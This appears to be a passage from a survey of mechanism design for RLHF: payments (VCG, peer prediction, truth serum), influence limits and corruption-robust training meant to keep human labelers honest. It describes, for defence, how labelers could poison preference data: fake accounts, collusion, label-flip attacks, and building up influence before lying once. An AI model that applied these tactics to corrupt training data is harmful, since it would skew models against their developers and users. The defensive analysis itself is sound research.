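The median algorithm needs to know who supplied each label because it fits each labeler separately. Pooled RLHF doesn't need this information, but it resembles a random dictatorship only if the developer fixes each labeler's share of the labels in advance. Users who rate answers in their own conversations choose what to rate and how often, so they could gain influence on the subjects they care about by rating more.

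Fitting weights separately for each person also takes many comparisons per person. In the Moral Machine data, which had 69 comparisons per person and 20 features, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of each person's other choices, when guessing would get 50%. In the kidney data, which had 480 comparisons per person and five features, they predicted 88%. That is close to the limit, because people changed their answers on 6.9% of the questions they saw twice. Fitting people's tastes in chatbot answers will take more than five features, and few labelers will make 480 comparisons on the right subjects.

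Ignoring the strength of preferences can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people train a travel chatbot that can cover museums, food and hiking. Each has a weight of 1 on their own favourite and −0.4 on the other two. Two of the three oppose each subject, so a majority vote sets all three subjects to −1, and everyone gets −0.2 instead of the 0.2 they would get if all three were set to 1. They could get the better result by agreeing to vote for everything, much as the flatmates could fill their playlist by lying together. Their lie would help all three, but other groups could use the same trick at outsiders' expense, and neither paper's guarantee covers lies by groups.

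A separate fit for each labeler is also a profile of that person, and on political questions it could reveal views they would rather keep private. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback Via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy while fitting the reward model and then derive the finished system from it. They show that this protection adds a loss beyond the ordinary estimation error. Their method produces a single reward model. Protecting a separate one for each labeler would probably reduce accuracy more, because one comparison is harder to hide among a person's 50 than among thousands from everybody.

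## Can payments buy honest feedback?

Medians and majority votes keep people honest by leaving out how strongly each person feels. Payments can make it possible to count strength of preference, because people are less tempted to exaggerate when it costs them money. But this works only on people who care what the model does. For labelers who care only about the fee, the payment has to depend on the quality of their labels.

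### Charging people for the loss they cause

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, the learner picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each person then pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others. Suppose three people share a chatbot that can follow policy A or policy B.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 6 |
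| Third person | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

If everyone is honest, A wins. Without the first person, B would have won, and the other two would have had 9 between them instead of nothing. The first person therefore pays 9 and keeps a gain of 1. The others pay nothing, because neither of them changes the result.

The second person could get B by claiming to value it at 8, raising B's total to 11. But without the second person, A would have won 10 to 3. The other two would get 3 instead of 10, so the second person would pay 7 for an outcome worth 6 to them.

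If $x^*$ is the chosen option and $v_j$ is the value that person $j$ reports, person $i$ pays

$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*).$$

Person $i$ can't change the first term. After paying, they are left with their own value for the chosen option, plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus that term. They therefore want the option with the highest total, and an honest report makes the rule pick it. So VCG is strategyproof and, if people are honest, it also maximises social welfare.

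### Fine-tuning for several customers

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a company that adapts one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company looks for the model that maximizes total reward minus a penalty for moving far from the original model.

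If the company charges nothing for influence, a group nearly always benefits from lying. Suppose a group values its least favourite answer at 0.3 and its favourite at 1. By reporting 0 instead of 0.3, it makes the unwanted answer rarer. Sun and colleagues prove that a group in this position can always gain by lying, whatever other groups report.

The payment is the VCG charge with the penalty included in the total. It makes reporting both its reward model and its size honestly a dominant strategy for each group. With the usual penalties, any other payment that keeps groups honest can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect, which leaves little room for a cheaper alternative. The method works only for objectives that add up people's utilities, so it doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF.

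Errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the company misreads each value in a reward model by at most $\varepsilon$, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying about its preferences. For 50 members and an error of 0.01, the limit is 1, the value a single member would get from a model that always gave their favourite answer.

Computing the charges is more of a problem. To know what a group owes, the company must work out which model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups require eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may require the company to pay a customer.

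Researchers tested the payments on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its tastes differed from the other group's. Once the researchers subtracted the payments, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried. To save computation, they chose among a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

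### Collusion, fake accounts and unequal wealth

VCG is strategyproof only against people who act alone. If B's two supporters each claim to value it at 11, B wins by 22 to 10. B would still win by 11 to 10 if either supporter were removed, so neither pays anything. A single supporter with two accounts can do the same by claiming 11 from each. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a group that overstates its size, but not one that registers twice under different names.

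The payments also have to leave the group. If the first person's 9 went to the other two, the second person could claim 6.9 for B instead of 6. A would still win, but the first person would pay 9.9, and the other two would receive the extra 0.9.

Wealth also affects the outcome, because the rule measures how much people care by how much they would pay. A wins even if 10 is a trivial sum to the first person and 6 is a day's wages to the second. If the first person has only 8 to spend, they can't afford the charge of 9, and B wins although its total value is lower.

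A company with ten business customers can manage these problems because it already bills those customers and can identify them. The problems are much harder with a free chatbot's users, who can open new accounts and may leave if rating an answer could cost them money. Labelers expect the developer to pay them, not charge them. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) reject payments partly because billing would be complicated.

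### Paying for answers nobody can check

VCG gives labelers who only want the fee no reason to read carefully. The developer could pay them for agreeing with other labelers, but this punishes honest people who expect to be in the minority.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a method called *peer prediction*. The system uses one person's report to forecast another person's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast was.

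An example in the paper's 2004 version shows the difference. Half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer will suspect the product is poor but still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the system paid for agreement, this buyer would do better to report being satisfied.

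Under peer prediction, the system turns a report of "dissatisfied" into a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. It turns "satisfied" into a forecast of 71%. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. The dissatisfied buyer can expect

$$0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46\approx-0.69$$

from an honest report, and

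$$0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29\approx-0.75$$

from a false one. The system can add a fixed amount to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores to make the difference large enough to be worth some effort.

The method has two weaknesses. It requires knowing how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy people. And honesty is a buyer's best choice only if the others are honest. If all buyers say "satisfied" regardless of their experience, each scores $\ln 0.71$, or about −0.34. Honest buyers average about −0.63, so buyers earn more if they all give the same uninformative answer. A buyer who said "dissatisfied" instead would score −0.62, so nobody gains by deviating.

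### Rewarding surprising agreement

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the system's prior knowledge. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If a share $x_k$ of people give answer $k$, and $y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, the score for giving that answer is

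$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}.$$

A second score rewards accurate predictions.

The rule removes the bias towards popular answers because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. In the product example, a dissatisfied buyer predicts that 46% of buyers will be dissatisfied, and a satisfied one predicts 29%. If the product is poor, 55% are dissatisfied, well above the mean prediction of 37%. A dissatisfied buyer thinks the product is probably poor and, with many buyers, can expect to score about 0.15 for an honest answer and −0.19 for a false one. If everyone gave the same answer and predicted that everyone would, they would all score zero, which is less than honest buyers score on average. The drawback is that people also have to make a prediction.

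Later rules avoid the prediction by comparing answers across several tasks. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for the comparisons used in RLHF. Suppose a labeler says that answer A is better than answer B. The system finds a third answer, C, that one colleague has compared with B and another has compared with A. The labeler's payment depends on how C did:

- C beat B and lost to A: the labeler earns 2.
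- C lost to B and beat A: the labeler loses 2.
- C won both or lost both: the labeler gets nothing.

If the Bradley-Terry scores are 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B, C beats B 73% of the time and beats A 27% of the time. A labeler who picks A earns 0.92 on average, one who picks B loses 0.92, and one who tosses a coin averages zero. Labelers also average zero if they all answer at random or all pick the option on the left. They could still earn as much as honest labelers if they all agreed to reverse their answers, but the developer could detect this with a few comparisons whose answers are obvious.

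Chen and colleagues calculated what the rule would have paid 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. This is a favourable test, because the researchers chose people of the same sex, similar age and mostly the same region to limit disagreement. It also doesn't show how people behave when the rule determines their pay.

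The rule can be expensive. A developer may need up to six times as many comparisons to find a suitable third answer for each pair. Few labelers would accept a job in which they might owe money, so the developer would probably add 2 to every payment. In the example, the coin-tosser then earns 2 and the careful labeler 2.92, so about two thirds of the careful labeler's pay does not depend on care. Miller and colleagues' 2002 working paper shows how to balance the budget by charging each person's payment to another rater, but then some raters have to pay.

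Chen and colleagues assume that labelers have broadly similar tastes and care only about their pay. On a divisive subject, a labeler whose payment depends on two people from the opposite camp may earn more by lying. A labeler who wants to steer the model will weigh the payment against the value of steering it. In a project with thousands of labelers, one false label changes so little that a few cents might deter it. A coordinated group has more to gain, and its members may also earn money by agreeing with one another.

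*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) later applied *peer prediction* without human labelers. It scores a language model's answer by how much that answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer.

### Bonuses for preference labelers

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer should check labelers' work and pay them to be careful. In their model, a labeler reads some of the comparisons properly and guesses the rest.

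The usual way to check a labeler is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. This works badly when people disagree for good reasons. Suppose that in every pair 70% of people prefer one answer, and the expert has the same 70% chance of choosing it. A labeler who reads everything will agree with the expert 58% of the time. One who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will agree 56.4% of the time, a difference that is almost impossible to detect without a very large sample. On three of four real preference datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels for each labeler, even under optimistic assumptions. A developer with the money for this could pay the experts to do the labeling instead.

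Asking labelers some questions twice detects guessing better than comparing their answers with an expert's. If a careful labeler repeats their answer 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats theirs 86% of the time. The gap is 9 points instead of 1.6, and it doesn't depend on whether the labeler shares the expert's tastes.

The developer can use these checks to set pay. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for labelers who pass a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. With more checks, both get closer to what the developer could achieve if it saw quality directly. The remaining shortfall is proportional to $1/n$ with rising pay, where $n$ is the number of checks, and to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with the bonus. Four times as many checks therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter with rising pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus. No contract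 can improve on the $1/n$ rate. Earlier research, which assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, had favoured the bonus.

Labelers who are paid for consistency can earn the money without reading the answers, since someone who always picks the longer one will pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. A consistency bonus could make that harder to establish, because it gives people without a view a reason to invent one and stick to it.

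These methods suit paid labelers better than ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but the user gets nothing for choosing carefully, and the developer can't easily ask again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest filtering users instead of paying them. A stronger and a weaker model each write one answer. If attentive users favour the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who favours it only half the time is probably clicking at random, and the developer can drop their labels. The filter would also drop a user who honestly likes the two models equally.

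### Paying in influence

For labelers who want influence, a developer can use influence itself as the reward. In Hao and Duan's scheme, labelers report how likely they think it is that the first of two answers is better. The system averages their reports, giving some labelers more weight than others. It later learns which answer really was better and updates each weight:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\; w_i\Big(1-\alpha\,\overline{(r_i-p)^2}\Big).$$

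Here $r_i$ is the labeler's report, $p$ is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how fast weights fall. The bar means an average over the round's questions.

Scoring labelers by squared error makes exaggeration unprofitable. A labeler who is 70% sure has an expected error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they report 1. Other formulas can reward lies. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Under this rule, a labeler who is 60% sure can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 0.6, and 0.6 if they report 0.8.

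The 2026 paper proves that over $T$ rounds with $N$ labelers, the scheme's total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. The limit on the average excess per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With five labelers and weekly rounds, it is still 0.27 after 100 weeks, which is no better a guarantee than reporting 50% every time would give. The scheme learned faster in a simulation, where the most accurate of five labelers had over 90% of the influence by round 500.

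The scheme depends on the system eventually learning the true answer. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience will reveal it. The 2026 paper uses questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested, which sensors in the road can check later. If the check is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a labeler's best report differs from the honest one by at most $\epsilon$. But the paper acknowledges that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. If a developer treated the majority opinion among customers as the truth, labelers with minority tastes would lose their influence by answering honestly.

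The proof also assumes that labelers care only about maximizing their weight. Someone who cares about one political question could answer everything else accurately, build up weight, and lie when that question comes up. If each round has 20 questions and $\alpha$ is 0.12, the value the paper recommends for five labelers and 100 rounds, a completely false answer reduces the liar's weight by at most 0.6%.

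## Can lying be made costly, or its influence limited?

A payment scheme has to attach a price to each lie, but some lies already cost money. A commuter who wants more buses can falsely claim in a survey, for free, that they take the bus every day, but they have to buy a ticket to appear in the ticket records. A learner that uses the records instead of the survey makes this lie expensive without charging anybody extra. Where lies stay cheap, a designer can instead limit how much they affect the result.

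### Learning from what people do for themselves

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that robots should learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. They assume that person $i$ chooses an action $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta\,R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[R_i\big(f(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big)\big].$$

Here $R_i$ measures how good an action is for person $i$, $\tau_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions, and $f$ is the rule that maps everyone's actions to the robot's action. The weight $\beta$ sets how much people care about the direct results of their own action compared with the results of the robot's action. Gibbard's theorem rules out nearly every strategyproof rule, but it doesn't account for the direct results of people's own actions.

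Suppose three colleagues each buy lunch. The next day, a kitchen robot cooks the dish that most of them bought, picking at random if there is a tie. One colleague values soup at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and pizza at 0.1. Of the other two, one buys curry and the other buys pizza. If the first colleague honestly buys soup, the three dishes tie, and the robot's meal is worth 0.33 to them on average. If they buy curry instead, curry wins and the robot's meal is worth 0.4, but their own lunch is worth 0.1 less. Lying therefore benefits them only if $\beta$, the weight they give their own lunch relative to the robot's meal, is below 2/3.

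| $\beta$ | Total if they buy soup | Total if they buy curry | Share of possible preferences that can make a lie pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | about 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.40 | 1/33 |

Fickinger and colleagues calculated the shares for $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$. The same geometry gives $1/(3+6\beta)$ for any weight $\beta$. The share never reaches zero, because someone who likes two dishes almost equally loses almost nothing by buying the one they like less.

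They also prove a condition that works for every possible rule. If the total reward from any course of action is a whole number from 0 to $M$, honesty is safe whenever $\beta>M$. A lie then loses the person at least $\beta$, since any worse action is worth at least 1 less, and it can gain them at most $M$. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes $\beta>M/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between a person's best action and a worse one. For the soup lover, the threshold is 0.5/0.1, or 5. This is far above the 2/3 that was enough in the example, because the condition has to cover rules under which one purchase decides everything.

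Such weights may be hard to reach. In the researchers' simulated grid, $\beta$ had to pass about 100 before the second person became honest and social welfare rose significantly. Fickinger and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their work that the weight rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. If the robot cooked the winning dish for five days, a $\beta$ of 1 would drop to 0.2, and the soup lover would buy curry. A robot is most useful when it does a job many more times than people do, but that is also when people's own actions discourage lying least. Recommender systems have the same problem, since the user who skipped a cat video gave up one pleasant video to improve the next nine.

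Honest actions also tell the robot only what each person likes best. Suppose one person values soup, curry and pizza at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Curry has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot serve each person a given dish only the first time they choose it. People who prefer to have good meals sooner will then work down their lists from best to worst. The robot finally picks a dish partly at random, with better odds for dishes that people chose early. With $m$ options, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$ times the expected result. For 100 options, that is a factor of about 21, ignoring constants, while a purely random choice can do 100 times worse than the best.

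### What a costly action leaves out

Tay, Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot, learned from messages that people could send with almost no consequences for themselves. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had read people's work accounts instead of an anonymous Twitter feed, because people would then have faced consequences for writing offensive messages.

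This is plausible but differs from the mechanism in their theorem, where an action is costly when it departs from what the person really likes. At work, the cost of a message depends on whether it is offensive, not whether it is sincere. A chatbot trained on work accounts would learn how people write when their employer might be reading. Tay is also an imperfect example of a system misled about preferences, since many of its offensive messages were ones users had told it to repeat.

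Actions with real consequences also depend on people's money, habits and options. One colleague may buy soup because it is cheap, despite preferring the curry. Another may buy pizza out of habit, or because the curry has run out by the time their shift ends. Neither is lying, but a robot that treated their purchases as wishes would serve them the wrong meal, and a higher $\beta$ wouldn't help. Fickinger and colleagues object on related grounds to schemes in which voters pay to show how much they care, because willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people's wealth differs. People with little money may also be unable to afford the action that would show what they want, a problem similar to the social burden in strategic classification.

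### Influence that raters have to earn

Someone paid to promote a film has nothing at stake in the recommendations and may rate it from hundreds of accounts. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) describes the Influence Limiter, a defence they first published in 2007. It gives a new account almost no influence and lets it earn more by contributing useful ratings.

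Suppose a site predicts how much Priya will like each film:

1. A rater scores a film, which changes the prediction for Priya.
2. Priya later watches the film and rates it herself.
3. The site works out how much the rater's score reduced or increased the error in its prediction, and adjusts the rater's balance accordingly.
4. The site limits the rater's influence on the next film, so that the most harm they can do is their balance plus a small allowance of $c/n$.

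An account can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good. An attacker with up to $n$ fake accounts can add at most $c$ to the total error across all films. If $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.001 units of damage. Raters who want influence also have a reason to be honest, because they earn influence by rating accurately.

Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because the site mostly ignores their ratings at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than $\log(n/c)$. In an idealised case where every useful rating doubles a rater's allowance, a newcomer needs about ten ratings to raise it from 0.001 to 1. For the same protection against a million fake accounts, a newcomer would need about 20.

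No algorithm with the same protection can reduce this loss by more than a constant factor in the worst case. An account that rates at random can look like a well-informed one until it has rated many films, so the site has to limit the influence of both. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a site can stay safe only by ignoring every honest rater.

The bound covers only immediate damage. A false rating can also distort the site's later predictions, which draw on all its ratings, and Resnick and Sami warn that attackers can easily anticipate this. As with Hao and Duan's weights, an attacker could earn influence by rating honestly and then use it for one lie. The method suits personal recommendations because Priya's own ratings decide who is useful to her. If a site used one average for everybody, raters with minority tastes would struggle to earn influence. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant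 Reputation Systems* (2016) offers communities a guarantee that avoids this problem. It limits the damage from each malicious user for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

A site can also cap everyone's influence without waiting to see who is accurate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, require that removing one voter changes no score by more than $L$, so that $F$ malicious voters can move a score by at most $F\cdot L$. The mean and the median both fail this test. If only one person has rated a video, each gives whatever score that person chose. The paper's alternative to the median picks the score $z$ that minimises

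$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s report. The squared term pulls the score towards zero. If $L$ is 0.1, one voter who reports 100 produces a score of 0.1, and 50 such voters produce a score of 5. For a single video, the rule is also strategyproof, because anyone who wants a higher score is already pulling it up as hard as they can.

But three honest people who love an obscure video can raise its score only to 0.3. Allouah and colleagues also give a capped version of the mean. If reports are between −1 and 1 and $L$ is 0.1, the capped mean is guaranteed to equal the ordinary mean once 80 people have voted.

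Tournesol, a platform that recommends videos using its contributors' judgements, applies a cap of this kind. According to *Solidago* (2022), which describes its scoring system, two contributors can raise a video's displayed score to at most 19.6 when $L$ is 0.1. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20, so getting one recommended takes at least three contributors, or one person with three fully trusted accounts.

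### Training on labels when some are false

Some RLHF methods limit the damage that corrupt labels do to the finished model, without using information about which account supplied each label. They assume that the share of corrupt labels stays at or below a certain level, but the limit applies whatever the liars want and however well they coordinate.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, give a guarantee of this type. An adversary inspects all $n$ comparisons and sets the labels on up to a share $\alpha$ of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

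$$C\left(\frac{\alpha}{s\,\xi}+\frac{1}{s\,\xi}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one true reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The lists of features and weights have lengths of at most 1 and $B$.
- The adversary can change labels but not prompts or answers.
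- The comparisons test every combination of features. The number $\xi$ measures how well they test the one they cover worst, and $n$ must be at least $8\ln(d/\delta)/\xi$.

The remaining quantity, $s=1/(2+e^{B}+e^{-B})$, is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve where preferences are strongest. When $s$ is small, labels carry little information about how strong a preference is.

More data shrinks the square-root term but not the corruption term. Suppose 1% of the labels are corrupt, there are ten features, and $B$ and $C$ are both 1. Even with the best possible coverage, $\xi$ can't exceed 0.1, so the corruption term is about 0.5. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so no model could lose more than 2. With 100 features the term would be about 5, which is above that maximum, so the guarantee would be empty, although the actual loss might still be small.

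The guarantee is weaker if the comparisons cover a good model's behaviour but not every combination of features. The corruption term then grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$ instead of $\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 1% enters the formula as 0.1 instead of 0.01. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same two rates for systems with several agents. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers training that collects comparisons as it goes, where an adversary sees each honest label and can flip a limited number of them.

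Protecting labelers' privacy can make corruption more harmful. In one standard method, a program randomly flips some labels before the developer sees them, and the developer corrects for the known flipping rate. That correction also magnifies any lies that an adversary adds after the flipping. With a privacy setting that flips 27% of labels, Zhou and colleagues' corruption term becomes about 2.2 times as large.

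*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) reduces the effect of false labels by treating them as outliers and adding a separate correction to the Bradley-Terry model for each comparison. This method outperformed standard RLHF in the paper's tests.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) limits the damage from false labels without trying to identify them. Its method is for DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. It removes the $K$ comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, which are those where the two answers differ most. In a severe test on 160,000 comparisons, an attacker flipped the 30% with the greatest potential impact. Removing them cut the distance between the trained model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018,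 where 0 means identical behaviour. The method helped much less against an attacker who aimed for a particular model, reducing the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when both models also had a penalty for moving far from their starting point.

The developer has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method throws away useful data. When the attack was small, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

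Corruption tolerance doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest. People may still gain a little by exaggerating, and if they all do so, the corrupt share is no longer small. The mechanism design that Kleine Buening and colleagues use accounts for this. Corruption-tolerant methods also assume one true reward, so if 20% of labelers sincerely want something different, the methods can't distinguish them from an attack.

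### Identity, scale and motive

| Approach | Identity | Scale | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | each person bears the results of their own action | people's own actions matter enough compared with the robot's | people care about those results |
| Influence Limiter | at most $n$ fake accounts | honest raters score many items | any, for the limit on damage |
| Fixed cap on influence | few fake accounts | many honest voters for each item | any |
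| Corruption-tolerant RLHF | not needed | at most a known share of labels is false | any |
| Strategyproof rules | one report per person | everyone may be tempted to lie | people care about the outcome |

Learning from actions that have real consequences for the person taking them is weak protection against someone with an outside motive. A curry company could pay people to buy its lunches and compensate them for missing out on soup. Capping each account's influence would still work against the company, but only if it couldn't easily open more accounts, which is why logins matter on a public leaderboard. A developer with a known group of paid labelers can check identities more easily and limit each person's share of the labels.

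A developer could use a strategyproof rule to keep most people honest and a corruption-tolerant method to handle the rest. But a filter that uses people's reports to decide whose labels to discard may create new reasons to lie. Someone could adjust their labels to avoid looking like an outlier, or to make a rival look like one. Yang and colleagues' trimming avoids this problem because it selects comparisons by how much the two answers being compared differ, which labelers can't change by lying.
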